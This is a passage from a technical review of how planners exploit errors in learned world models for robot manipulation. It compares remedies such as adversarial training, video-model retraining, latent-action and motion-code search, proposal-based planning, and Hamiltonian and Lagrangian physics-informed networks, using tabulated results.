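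Agrawal and colleagues point to the shape of the predicted cost to explain the gap. They conclude that missing data isn't necessarily the cause and that more data and computation alone won't make gradient planning viable. Adversarial training made the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions and removed many local minima, while online retraining hardly changed it. This fits the earlier example, where the ripple in the predicted height was a tiny error with a steep slope.

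The evidence against retraining is limited. Agrawal and colleagues retrained for one epoch, on 500 to 6,000 planned trajectories depending on the task, and their comparison covers only gradient planning. Longer retraining, or retraining for CEM, might give a different result.

Adversarial training has a weakness near contact. It changes the action but still treats the recorded outcome as correct. In free space the recorded outcome is nearly right, because a slightly different command produces a slightly different position. But at the edge of a grasp, a small change can decide whether the carton rises. If the carton rose in the recording, training teaches the model that it rises in both cases, which is the error behind the false lift. The risk depends on the size of the changes. On Wall, Agrawal and colleagues found that large changes to the image features reduced planning success. They did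 not test the method on a real robot.

A robot has to choose which plans to try before retraining. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use the same measure of disagreement in two ways. It counts against an action while the policy trains inside the model. When the robot collects new data, the sign of $\alpha$ changes, so the robot favours actions that promise a high reward but have uncertain outcomes, such as the missed grasp on which four networks disagree with the fifth. They report that this nearly doubled the sample efficiency of the methods they added it to. Seeking disagreement wouldn't lead the robot to an error that all the networks share, whereas executing the planner's preferred plan would.

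### Policies trained inside video models

Retraining has become common in work on vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Training on real robots is slow, so researchers train the policy inside a video model that generates the next frames after each command. Another network classifies the generated video as a success or a failure. If the video shows a successful grasp where the real gripper would miss, the policy still receives the full reward.

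Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *WoVR* how this misleads training. Their algorithm generates a group of attempts and makes the actions in those with above-average reward more likely. If two of eight attempts are false successes and the other six fail, the average reward is 0.25, so both false successes score above average and the policy learns to produce more of them.

As the policy changes, it also moves away from the behaviour the video model was trained on. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits.

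Jiang and colleagues respond with three changes. They build a more stable video model, which always receives the first real frame along with the latest generated ones. They start many practice attempts shortly before a critical moment, especially one where the current policy fails, so that fewer generated frames come before the grasp. They also update the video model once during training. It first trains on 1,500 recorded attempts by the original policy. After some practice, the improved policy makes 1,000 more attempts in the real environment, and the model trains on those as well.

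They compared the result with WMPO, which used the same total of 2,500 recordings to train its video model before the policy began to practise. The table gives average success rates in percent. LIBERO is a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They tested each real arm on three tasks, with 30 trials per task.

| Test | Original policy | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, policy trained on few demonstrations | 40.5 | 50.9 | 69.5 |
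| LIBERO, policy trained on all demonstrations | 88.1 | 92.4 | 96.0 |
| Real Franka arm | 51.1 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| Real AgileX Piper arm | 15.5 | 18.9 | 28.9 |

Practice inside an imperfect model therefore improved real performance, even without an update. It is harder to tell how much the update added, because WoVR also differs from WMPO in its video model and in where the practice attempts start. The success rates don't measure how often the generated videos still contained false successes.

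Other work combines similar updates with better examples of failure. *VLAW* (2026) attributes the optimism of video models to training data that contains mostly successful demonstrations. It fine-tunes the model on the policy's real attempts, including the failures, and adds more attempts after each round. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains its model on a mixture of successes and near-successes, because video models follow commands least precisely in attempts that narrowly fail. It reports that real-world success improved by 36.7% on one task and 26.6% on another after two rounds of updating both the policy and the model.

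*HaWMPO* (2026) applies a penalty instead. A separate network estimates how unreliable each generated attempt is, and unreliable attempts have less influence on the policy. The network learns from inconsistencies in depth, differences in image features and deviations in the trajectory. On LIBERO, the method did better than the alternatives the paper tested. The paper acknowledges that these signals may miss some kinds of false prediction, and a policy could learn to produce the ones they miss.

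### What replanning corrects and what it repeats

Not every planner shows a large gap between prediction and execution. Spieler and Behnke found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright. They suggest that the differences were small because the prediction horizon was short enough and replanning after every step compensated for model errors.

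The simple task and short search may also explain the result. Acrobot has one motor and involves no contact, while Boney and colleagues had found exploitation mainly in tasks with many motors. In this experiment, Dream-MPC took five sequences based on a learned policy and improved each with one gradient step. This required 75 model evaluations per decision, compared with 120,000 for the CEM planner. Liu and colleagues found that optimism grew as gradient search continued, so a single step leaves little opportunity for exploitation. The result shows that a short search can avoid exploitation on an easy task, but not what a longer search would do with the same model.

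Replanning corrects drift because each search starts from a new observation, but it can't undo damage such as a dropped carton or excess pressure in a reactor.

Replanning can also make exploitation worse, as Boney and colleagues pointed out. To save time, planners usually start each search from the previous plan. With a 30-step horizon and one action executed at a time, an action added at the end of the plan goes through 30 searches before the robot executes it, or 150 rounds of CEM if each search runs five. Later searches use newer observations, which may expose a bad plan, but they also give the planner more chances to refine an error.

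How much replanning helps depends on whether the same error returns. In Tian and colleagues' tests on Cube, replanning lowered CEM's failure rate only from 36% to 30%. If a second attempt had an independent 36% chance of failure, two attempts would leave only 13% of problems unsolved. Many failures therefore probably came from particular scenes rather than bad luck in the search, although some problems may have been impossible to solve in the time allowed.

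Boney and colleagues train the model on new experience only after each episode ends. A missed grasp leaves both the carton's position and the model's weights unchanged, so the planner can choose the same grasp again during the rest of the episode.

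## Does planning over latent actions or learned motions narrow the gap?

A penalty lets the planner propose any sequence of motor commands but scores suspicious ones lower. A planner can instead search over short numerical codes that a trained decoder turns into movements like those in the recordings. If no code decodes to fingers closing beside the carton, the planner can't choose the false lift, however well the model predicts it would turn out.

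Ke, Singh and colleagues (2019) made an early version of this argument in *Learning Dynamics Model in Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating the Long Term Future*, where they proposed optimising latent variables instead of raw actions. Their model is a recurrent network that draws a latent variable at every step and decodes it into an action and the next observation. The planner generates several sequences, picks the one with the highest predicted reward and replans after a few actions. Because the network had learned to turn latent variables into recorded trajectories, they expected the chosen plan to stay where the model is valid.

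With a decoder $D$ and $M$ codes that each cover several steps, the planning problem becomes

$$\min_{z_1,\dots,z_M} C(\hat s_{H+1}), \qquad \text{with actions } a = D(z, s).$$

This also makes the search smaller. The planner has to choose 120 numbers for the 30-step carton plan, but only 12 if it uses three four-number codes, each covering ten steps.

However, the decoder and the model have learned only from codes that belong to recorded behaviour. A planner that can choose any numbers can pick a code far from all of those, where the results are as arbitrary as they are for unfamiliar commands. Protection therefore depends on where the planner searches as well as on what the codes mean.

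### What the codes stand for

A macro-action is a code for a sequence of commands. An encoder might compress ten successive commands into a few numbers, and a model directly predicts the state after the tenth command from those numbers.

A motion code describes the path of the robot's body, such as the gripper's position and opening over 20 steps. Another network then produces the commands that move the body along that path. The distinction between motions and commands matters because the same commands can produce different motions, for instance when the gripper is pressing against the table.

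In a generative model, the code is noise, a long list of random numbers that the model turns into a complete trajectory. The planner searches for noise whose trajectory ends at the goal.

A model can also learn latent actions from video without recorded commands. An inverse model takes two successive frames and produces a code, and a forward model predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code. Training rewards anything in the code that improves this prediction, including the motion of a carton in the scene. A planner could then select "the carton rises" as if it were an action. The robot also needs a way to translate the chosen code into commands.

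There is little evidence on how well plans made with such codes work. The simple planning tests in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* used robot recordings, which show only what the recorded commands did, so they reveal little about what a different plan would have done.

### Searching the noise of a generative model

GPWM, the particle model built by Ren and colleagues, allows an unusually direct comparison between searching over raw commands and searching over noise, because the same trained network supports both. They hid the gripper's future motion in a random half of the training examples, so the network learned both to predict how objects respond to a given gripper motion, like an ordinary learned dynamics model, and to generate the motion of the gripper and objects together from noise when no gripper motion is given.

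For a noise vector $z$, let $c(z)$ be the predicted final centre of the object and $g$ the target. One planner changes the noise by gradient descent,

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z \|c(z) - g\|,$$

which Ren and colleagues call latent noise optimisation. It usually draws at least 32 samples, keeps the best few and improves each with five gradient steps. A small penalty keeps the noise statistically similar to the Gaussian noise used in training. Another planner applies CEM to the noise. In both cases, the robot follows the generated gripper path to the end without observing the scene again.

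The three simulated tasks differ in how much skilled contact they require. In Picking, a gripper has to grasp an object, in some trials a milk carton, and carry it to a target 15 cm higher and up to 15 cm to the side. In Pushing, a rod usually has to move around a block before it can push the block in the right direction. In Pile Manipulation, a paddle sweeps loose material towards a target.

The table gives progress as a percentage of the initial distance to the target. The number before each arrow is the model's prediction for the chosen plan, and the number after it is the result in the simulator. PointWorld is a different particle model, which Ren and colleagues adapted and trained on the same data.

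| Search | Pushing | Pile Manipulation | Picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPWM, gradient descent on noise | 89 → 57 | 27 → 23 | 89 → 56 |
| GPWM, CEM on noise | 94 → 48 | 21 → 21 | 70 → 40 |
| GPWM, CEM on raw commands | 23 → 0 | 7 → 1 | 78 → 0 |
| PointWorld, CEM on raw commands | 37 → 1 | 29 → 19 | 98 → 0 |

Exploitation was clearest in the picking task. When CEM searched over raw commands, it found plans that GPWM predicted would bring the object 78% of the way to the target, but none of that progress occurred in the simulator. PointWorld predicted 98%, based on the contactless lifts described earlier. When the planner searched over the noise of the same GPWM network instead, the gripper grasped the object before lifting it, and more than half the predicted progress occurred in the simulator.

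On Pushing, the search over raw commands failed differently, in that it found no plan that scored well even under the model. Its best plans had predicted progress of only 23% and 37%. The rod jittered and rarely moved around the block.

A planner can also exploit model errors when it fails to find the right contact. An object can't make progress toward a raised target until the gripper holds it. If none of the candidate plans includes a grasp, they are all equally bad in reality, and the model's errors alone determine which one ranks first.

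Pile Manipulation needs less skill, because even random paddle strokes move some material the right way. On this task, the raw-command search with PointWorld achieved 19%, close to the 21% and 23% of the noise searches.

A planner with a wider gap can still perform better. On Pushing, CEM on noise lost 46 percentage points between prediction and execution, twice as many as CEM on raw commands with the same network. But it still moved the block 48% of the way, while the raw-command plans didn't move it any closer.

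The raw-command search in this comparison was weak. It drew each frame's motion independently, which made candidates jerky, and on Picking it scored at most 288 GPWM rollouts to choose 420 numbers, while Tian and colleagues' CEM planner scored 9,000. The noise search also benefited from what the network had learned about how grippers approach and grasp objects, while the raw-command search had to find a grasp by chance. The results therefore show that recorded behaviour helps guide the search, but they don't measure how much of the benefit comes from avoiding model errors.

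The noise searches still lost between 30 and 46 points on Picking and Pushing, possibly because the noise determines the object's motion as well as the gripper's. Suppose that for one gripper path, the carton stays in the fingers in half of the generated futures and slips out in the other half. The planner will pick noise from the half where it stays. The robot can follow the gripper path but can't control the friction, so the carton may still slip. The planner therefore overestimates its chance of success even if the model's probabilities are exactly right. The method of Ke and colleagues has the same problem, because its latent variables help determine the next observation.

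GPWM could test for this by keeping the chosen gripper path fixed and regenerating the object's response with fresh noise. Some of the loss may also come from the controller, which must follow the generated path in the simulator.

### When the search leaves the recorded macro-actions

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added macro-actions to LeWorldModel, which otherwise plans with raw commands. They left the original model unchanged and trained an upper level that predicts the image features at the end of each macro-action. CEM searches for macro-actions whose predicted final features match the goal. The features predicted after the first macro-action become a subgoal, and the original planner searches for commands that reach it.

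This extra level was meant to help with distant goals, but at first it made planning worse. On PushT, success fell from 94.0% to 89.3% for goals 25 steps ahead. The table shows the success rates for more distant goals.

| Planner | Goal 50 steps ahead | Goal 75 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel alone | 52.7 | 18.0 |
| Free search over macro-actions | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| Search near recorded macro-actions | 48.7 | 32.7 |
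| Search near recorded macro-actions, subgoals kept for the whole episode | 64.0 | 22.0 |

To find the cause, Caselli and colleagues replaced the generated subgoals with features of real later frames. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%, so the original planner could follow good subgoals, but the upper level was supplying bad ones.

They also examined the upper model's predictions for plans of two macro-actions. The recorded macro-actions had led to the final state, but the model predicted they would miss it by 0.216 (mean squared difference between features). CEM found macro-actions with a predicted miss of only 0.011, so it was selecting plans based on differences much smaller than the model's own error. The predicted halfway state was 0.347 away from the recorded one for CEM's plans and 0.081 away for the recorded macro-actions. Some of that distance could reflect a different but valid route,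 but the decoded images of CEM's subgoals were blurred and didn't match block positions the agent could reach.

Caselli and colleagues' remedy was to keep the search near recorded behaviour. They encoded action sequences from the training data and drew CEM's candidates by making small changes to those codes. This more than doubled success for the farthest goals. It also helped at 50 steps, but the result was still slightly worse than planning with no upper level.

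At that distance, the planner did best when it ran the upper search once and kept the resulting list of subgoals. At 75 steps, keeping the list hurt performance, probably because the planner followed an inaccurate list for longer. Each figure is the best result from a sweep over planner settings, so results on new problems might be lower.

### Codes for the robot's own movement

*What Should World Models Plan Over?* (Zhang, Chandra and da Silva, 2026) compared macro-actions with motion codes. The comparison started from HWM, a hierarchical world model that plans with macro-actions, and kept its image encoder frozen. The paper's own planner, MotionPort, describes the robot by a few chosen features of its body, such as the gripper's pose and opening. An encoder compresses the path of these features into four numbers. One network turns this code and the current body state into motor commands,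 and another predicts the image features that will follow.

The code contains no information about the objects. A planner can use it to choose where the gripper goes, but the dynamics model still has to predict whether the carton moves with it. The planner therefore can't select a lucky outcome as it can with noise.

Zhang and colleagues also wanted similar codes to stand for similar movements. For pairs of recorded movements, they compare the distance $\delta_z$ between the codes with the distance $\delta_x$ between the body paths, and they add the term

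$$\left(\frac{\delta_z}{r_z}-\frac{\delta_x}{r_x}\right)^2$$

to the training error, where $r_z$ and $r_x$ put the distances on a common scale. A small step in the search then tends to make a small change in the movement.

The next table compares validation error with planning error, which is the prediction error on the actions each planner selected. Errors are in feature units for PushT and in centimetres for Cube. The middle version of MotionPort lacks only the distance term.

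| Task and planner | Validation error | Planning error | Ratio | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, macro-actions | 2.81 | 19.00 | 6.76 | 47.3 |
| PushT, MotionPort without distance term | 2.80 | 3.39 | 1.21 | 71.3 |
| PushT, MotionPort | 2.89 | 3.43 | 1.19 | 92.7 |
| Cube, macro-actions | 0.42 | 5.69 | 13.65 | 61.3 |
| Cube, MotionPort without distance term | 0.70 | 1.38 | 1.97 | 85.3 |
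| Cube, MotionPort | 0.68 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 97.3 |

On recorded movements, HWM was about as accurate as MotionPort on PushT and more accurate on Cube. But on the actions its own planner selected, its error was 7 to 14 times larger. So replacing raw commands with latent actions doesn't by itself prevent a planner from selecting actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly.

To check that the network wasn't the cause, Zhang and colleagues gave one HWM predictor the candidate commands from both planners, starting from the same 100 Cube states. Its average error was 52.7 on the commands from the macro-action search and 1.6 on those from MotionPort.

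The positions of the codes help explain this difference. On Cube, HWM's encoder maps every recorded macro-action to a code on the surface of a sphere, but the planner's search is not restricted to that surface. Zhang and colleagues found that 59% of the codes HWM's planner selected lay farther from their nearest recorded neighbour than 99% of validation codes did, compared with 0.3% of the codes selected with MotionPort.

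The predictor was already unreliable on random macro-actions before any optimisation. At one planning step, its error was 31.5 for the random starting candidates and 89.7 for the best 20 after the search. Poor starting codes therefore account for part of the final error, but optimisation nearly tripled the initial error.

A large ratio can also have a simpler cause, which is that the predictor receives different commands from the ones the environment executes. On a hard version of FourRoom, in which an agent must cross three doorways, HWM's planning error was 21 times its validation error. Most of the planning error came from commands beyond the permitted range, which the environment clipped before execution. When Zhang and colleagues gave the predictor the clipped commands, the planning error fell from 10.59 to 1.40, less than three times the validation error.

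### Which part of MotionPort closes the gap?

MotionPort differs from HWM's planner in more than its codes. Learned priors, which are generators trained on recorded motion codes, supply half of the starting candidates. The cost includes a learned estimate of the time needed to reach the goal and a penalty on disagreement between two dynamics models. Before execution, HWM's original predictor checks the commands decoded from the best plans, and the robot executes the commands whose predicted outcome best matches the intended one. In one set of tests on Cube, this check replaced the planner's top choice in 71% to 90% of first decisions.

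The effect of the priors depends on the task. Without them, MotionPort's success falls from 97% to 58% on Cube and from 100% to 19% on hard FourRoom, compared with 61% and 23% for macro-actions without a prior. On PushT, however, motion codes without a prior reach 81%, compared with 47% for macro-actions. A learned prior raises the success of macro-actions to 56% on PushT and 71% on Cube, so the prior alone doesn't explain MotionPort's results either.

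The version without the distance term keeps the priors, the penalty, the goal estimate and the final check. On PushT, its ratio is practically the same as the full method's, but it solves 21 percentage points fewer problems. So accurate predictions for the selected plans are not enough for success.

A count of lost goals on Cube shows how a planner can fail with an accurate prediction. Zhang and colleagues looked at decisions made when the cube already lay within 4 cm of its target:

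| Planner | Cube started at target | Cube then left target | Model had predicted it would stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-actions | 106 | 45 | 44 |
| MotionPort without distance term | 113 | 76 | 18 |
| MotionPort | 41 | 3 | 0 |

With macro-actions, the model nearly always wrongly predicted that the cube would stay at the target. Without the distance term, the model correctly predicted most of the cases where the cube left, but the planner chose those plans anyway. Either the search had found nothing better, or the cost, which is computed from image features, did not increase when the cube left the target.

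Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of the distance term to the smoother search it creates. On Cube, the term raises the rank correlation between code distance and movement distance from 0.78 to 0.94. On PushT, the correlation is 0.94 without the term, the same as for macro-actions, and 0.92 with it. Success rises on PushT too, so better agreement between the distances can't be the whole explanation.

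A method with a higher ratio of planning error to validation error can still succeed more often. On a hard version of AntMaze, the ratio is 15.9 for MotionPort and 12.0 for macro-actions, but MotionPort succeeds in 58% of trials and macro-actions in 14%. MotionPort's planning error is less than half that of macro-actions, but its ratio is higher because its validation error is smaller by an even larger factor.

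Comparing predicted with real progress avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues gave both planners the same learned estimate of the time needed to reach the goal and measured how much each plan reduced it. Macro-action plans were predicted to reduce the estimate by 0.912 but reduced it by 0.198, or 22% of the prediction. MotionPort's plans were predicted to reduce it by 0.491 and reduced it by 0.340, or 69%.

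When the macro-action planner minimised the distance between image features instead, its predicted reduction on the same scale was only 0.060, and it achieved 0.078. The large overestimate appeared only when the planner optimised the new estimate. That estimate followed the routes through the maze much better than feature distance did, but it didn't improve the macro-action planner's success rate, which went from 14% to 12%, while MotionPort's rose from 38% to 58%.

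Zhang and colleagues also attached MotionPort to two other world models, LeWorldModel and H-JEPA, and it improved success in all seven task settings. They also tested the restricted macro-action search of Caselli and colleagues, which reached 18% success on PushT and 4% on Cube, compared with 40% and 31% for LeWorldModel with raw commands. The success of macro-action search evidently depends heavily on the test conditions or planner settings.

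### Proposing first and optimising briefly

If long searches find model errors, a planner can search less by having a trained generator propose the plans. Liu and colleagues built CriticJEPA this way after finding that prolonged gradient search mostly increased optimism. They train the generator on stretches of recorded behaviour, treating the state the robot actually reached as the goal and the recorded actions as the way to reach it. At planning time, the generator receives the current state and the new goal and proposes up to a few hundred plans, and the frozen H-JEPA model picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. CriticJEPA uses this method for both upper-level subgoals and motor commands.

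At the 720 AntMaze moments that Liu and colleagues had used to study gradient search, picking the best of 100 proposals gave an executed error of 20.2, compared with gradient search's lowest error of 22.8. The proposals also produced fewer physically impossible subgoals. When Liu and colleagues translated the upper level's subgoals into maze coordinates, 0.31% lay inside walls with proposals, compared with 2.31% with gradient search.

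CriticJEPA can improve each proposal with a few gradient steps before the model picks one. These steps minimise

$$C(a) + \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\|a - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2,$$

where $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the original proposal and $d$ the number of entries in the plan. The added term, or anchor, discourages large changes.

The table gives results on AntMaze for three separately trained world models. Computation is in trillions of arithmetic operations per episode.

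| Planner | Success (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search from random actions | 67.6 | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no selection | 44.7 | 0.25 |
| Best of many proposals | 78.7 | 1.62 |
| Best of fewer proposals after five gradient steps | 89.1 | 5.11 |

The single proposal succeeds less often than gradient search, so the generator alone doesn't explain the gain. Ranking the proposals with the model adds 34 points, although the same model ranked the results of long gradient searches no better than chance.

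The number of gradient steps seems to matter more than the anchor. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so changing every entry of a plan by one unit on the normalised action scale adds only 0.1 to the cost. In their earlier test, gradient search lowered the predicted error by about 10, so the anchor is a weak restraint. With the anchor, success on one AntMaze model rose from 84.0% without gradient steps to 94.7% after two, then fell to 91.3% after ten and 90.7% after twenty.

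On Cube with a two-level model, a single proposal solved every problem, as did the best of many proposals. With only five gradient steps per proposal, success fell to 92%. That version also used fewer proposals than the best-of-many version, but since one proposal was enough, the gradient steps are the more likely cause.

An engineer can restrict a search with much simpler tools. Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, use a planner to help a robot policy that has stopped making progress. They start from the policy's own proposed actions and vary them only in directions that are common in recorded actions. For chunks of ten steps with six numbers each, 13 directions account for 98% of the variation in the recordings, so CEM searches 13 numbers instead of 60. If $V$ contains these directions and $\Lambda$ the variance along each, a candidate changes the policy's actions by

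$$\delta = 0.6\,V\Lambda^{1/2}\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. This rules out most jerky plans without a trained decoder.

On simulated tasks with shifted starting positions, the complete system raised the policy's success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. On a real arm, it raised another policy's success rate from 40% to 60%. Crosby and colleagues state that the restriction reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. Their planner also never changes the gripper's opening, so it can't correct a grasp that the policy closes too early.

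Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2025), in *Planning as Descent*, give up step-by-step prediction altogether. They train an energy function $E$ that scores an entire future trajectory of state features $z$, given the past and the goal. Unlike the energy penalty of Boney and colleagues, which scores single transitions, it can take the whole course of a plan into account. The planner starts from a noisy trajectory and repeats

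$$z \leftarrow p\big(z - \eta\,\nabla_z E(z)\big),$$

where the network $p$, called a projector, moves the result back towards features that belong to real observations. Training uses the same steps to restore recorded trajectories after adding noise, so the energy function learns from the kind of search that will later use it.

Vélez García and colleagues report 95% success on cube tasks when training on narrow expert demonstrations, compared with at most 68% for earlier methods. They argue that their approach avoids model exploitation because it has no forward model, but its energy function can also be wrong. The planner chooses the future states directly, so only the energy and the projector prevent it from planning a trajectory in which the carton rises with nothing lifting it. A separate network then has to find commands that produce the planned trajectory, and the success rate doesn't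 show how closely the robot followed it.

### The price of staying close to the data

All these methods make some plans harder to find, including good ones. Let $a_Z$ be the best plan within the restricted set, $a^*$ the best plan overall and $\hat a$ the plan that the planner picks from the restricted set. With $\epsilon$ as the optimism of a plan, the robot's loss satisfies

$$C(\hat a) - C(a^*) \;\le\; \big[C(a_Z) - C(a^*)\big] + \big[\epsilon(\hat a) - \epsilon(a_Z)\big].$$

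The first bracket is the performance lost by restricting the plans. It is zero if the best plan resembles the recordings, and grows as the restriction excludes good plans. The second bracket is the earlier optimism bound, applied to the restricted set. A restriction can reduce it by excluding plans whose performance the model overestimates.

A planner that samples candidates from a generative model is less likely to find behaviours that are rare in the data. If one recorded trajectory in 10,000 shows a gripper reaching behind an obstacle, a well-trained generator will produce that movement about equally rarely, and a pool of 96 random candidates has about a 1% chance of containing it. Gradient descent or CEM can still move towards it, but only if the intermediate plans also score better under the model. Sampling also protects the planner from false lifts, as long as the generator seldom produces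 them.

Several of these planners still allow some unusual plans. MotionPort draws half of its starting candidates from a Gaussian distribution instead of the learned priors. Ke and colleagues went further and trained a separate exploration policy to find trajectories to which their model assigned low probability, then added those trajectories to the training data.

Without such exploration, a robot trained only on cartons gripped from the sides may never evaluate a plan to lift one by its top flap, even if its model would predict the result correctly.

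## How can physical laws be built into a learned model?

Restricting the search makes false lifts harder to find but leaves them in the model. An engineer can instead prevent the model from predicting some of them by writing a physical rule into the equations that turn the network's output into the next state. The rule then holds for every plan, including plans unlike anything in the recordings.

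### Penalties and fixed equations

The easier method is to add a penalty to the training error. Let $\kappa(s,a)$ measure how badly the prediction for state $s$ and action $a$ breaks a rule. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f(s,a)-s'\|^2+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(s,a)^2,$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The second average can include states and actions that nobody has recorded, because checking the rule doesn't require the real outcome. An engineer could place an imaginary gripper 20 cm from the carton, try thousands of commands and penalise every predicted rise.

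But the penalty only makes violations rarer. Suppose it cuts the share of candidate plans with a false lift from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. A search through 9,000 independent candidates still has a 59% chance of finding at least one.

A rule built into the model's equations holds for every input. If a mass must be positive, for example, the network can output any number $y$ and the model can use $e^y$ as the mass. In *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026) observe that a penalty acts only during training, while a rule in the architecture also acts when the robot uses the model. About 71% of the methods in their survey put the physics in the architecture. In *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2023), a penalty became redundant once the architecture enforced the same property.

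### Networks that learn an energy

For a robot arm, let $q$ be the list of joint angles and $\dot q$ their speeds. The arm has kinetic energy $\tfrac12\dot q^\top M(q)\,\dot q$, where the matrix $M$ describes its inertia, and potential energy $V(q)$. Lagrangian mechanics derives the equation of motion from these two quantities:

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + c(q,\dot q) + \nabla V(q) = \tau.$$

Here $\tau$ is the list of torques on the joints, and $c$, which covers effects such as centrifugal force, follows from $M$ by differentiation. Lutter, Ritter and Peters introduced the deep Lagrangian network (DeLaN) in 2019. It learns $M$ and $V$ and computes everything else from the equation. It builds the inertia matrix as $M = KK^\top$, where $K$ is a triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal, so that any movement has positive kinetic energy. Without this constraint, the model could predict a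 negative mass, and a planner could draw energy from it without limit.

The networks for $M$ and $V$ receive only the joint angles, so the equation determines how the motion depends on speed. This helps when a planner chooses speeds that are not in the recordings.

Multiplying the equation by $\dot q$ gives the energy balance. If the torques consist of motor torques $u$ and a friction term $-D\dot q$, where $D$ is a matrix with $\dot q^\top D\,\dot q \ge 0$, then

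$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(\tfrac12\dot q^\top M\dot q + V\Big) = \dot q^\top u - \dot q^\top D\,\dot q \;\le\; \dot q^\top u.$$

The predicted energy can't rise by more than the work of the motors, whatever actions the planner chooses.

A Hamiltonian network describes the same physics with momenta $p = M\dot q$ in place of speeds. In the original version by Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), a network outputs a single number, the total energy $\hat H(q,p)$, and its slopes give the motion:

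$$\dot q = \frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial q}.$$

Along any predicted trajectory $\hat H$ stays constant, because the change due to $q$ and the change due to $p$ cancel exactly. Port-Hamiltonian networks add friction and motor commands. In the form used in *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems* (2025), the second equation becomes

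$$\dot p = -\frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial q} - D\,\frac{\partial \hat H}{\partial p} + G(q)\,u,$$

where $G$ determines how each command changes each momentum. The friction term can only lower $\hat H$, so any increase has to come from the commands.

A planner can still exploit this scheme if the network learns every entry of $G$, because a gripper command may then act directly on the carton's momentum. The carton then rises with the gripper 20 cm away, and the energy balance holds because the push is counted as motor work. An engineer can prevent this by setting the entries of $G$ to zero for every object without a motor.

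Ensuring that the learned energy is right is harder. Lifting a 0.5 kg carton by 15 cm takes 0.74 joules. If $\hat H$ is wrongly flat above the table, the model can predict that the same lift takes no energy. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* that a good fit to the data doesn't prevent this. Training compares only the slopes of $\hat H$ with the recorded motion, and small errors in the slopes can add up to a large error in the energy.

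Ordinary networks learn smooth energy functions more easily than finely detailed ones, according to *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette, 2026). The paper splits the energy into separate terms for the system's physical interactions and reports more accurate energy slopes and long rollouts. Fine detail probably matters most at contact, where the energy of two bodies rises steeply as they press together. A network that smooths out this rise could let one body pass through the other while conserving $\hat H$ perfectly.

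The guarantee also breaks when a rollout advances in discrete time steps, because the equations hold in continuous time. For a weight on a spring that completes one swing in 6.3 seconds, the simplest stepping rule with steps of 0.1 seconds multiplies the system's energy by 1.01 at each step, or by 2.7 over 100 steps, even if $\hat H$ is exact. Variational integrator networks avoid most of this drift by building in a stepping rule that preserves the structure of the mechanical equations.

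### Results in control

Piccinini and colleagues list many robots controlled with such models. DeLaN has computed the torques for a real arm following a given path, and a version trained only in simulation let an MPC controller adapt to new manipulation tasks without further training. MPC has also controlled a real cart and pole using a variational integrator network that includes motor forces. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) describes real flights in which a quadrotor followed trajectories using a port-Hamiltonian model.

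A controller that follows a given path has little room to exploit model errors, because it computes the torques for that path and doesn't search for whatever scores best. Policy training tests exploitation more directly. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained policies inside a Lagrangian model using the model's gradients. According to Piccinini and colleagues, this gave better performance from less data than an ordinary network on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a two-link acrobot. Better performance doesn't show that the policies' predicted rewards came closer to their real ones, however, and none of these systems involves contact. Piccinini and colleagues note that most tests of Lagrangian models use systems with few joints, and they call contact-rich tasks an open challenge for variational integrators.

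Several groups have applied the idea to camera images. *Physically Native World Models* (2026) proposes to encode past frames as positions and momenta, advance them in time with Hamiltonian equations, and decode the result into video. These predictions would then be used to compare candidate actions. *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models* (2026) uses a similar design for manipulation, with added terms for actions and friction.

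In these models, the network learns both the coordinates and the energy. The learned energy need not match the physical energy, so a state decoded as a floating carton may have the same learned energy as one decoded as a carton on the table. The models conserve the learned energy exactly, but this may do little to keep the decoded scene physically realistic.

*HaM-World* (2026) argues that a strict Hamiltonian model is too restrictive for systems with friction and control, so it mixes the Hamiltonian update with that of an ordinary network and plans with CEM. The mixed model can keep energy nearly constant when no action is taken and still fit contact and friction, but it no longer guarantees that the physical law holds. CEM can therefore search for states in which the ordinary network adds energy.

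A model with a built-in physical law can also be retrained. *Co-Learning Port-Hamiltonian Systems and Optimal Energy-Shaping Control* (2026) alternates between refining the model on trajectories produced by the current controller and optimising the controller on the refined model.

### Equal and opposite pushes

Momentum is easier to conserve than energy because its formula uses only masses and velocities. If a model represents a scene as many small parts that push on one another, these pushes conserve total momentum when every push on part $i$ from part $j$ comes with an equal and opposite push on $j$. *Learning to Simulate Unseen Physical Systems with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) does this by computing one message for each pair of parts and using it with opposite signs for the two directions. The pushes then add up to zero, and the model computes half as many messages.

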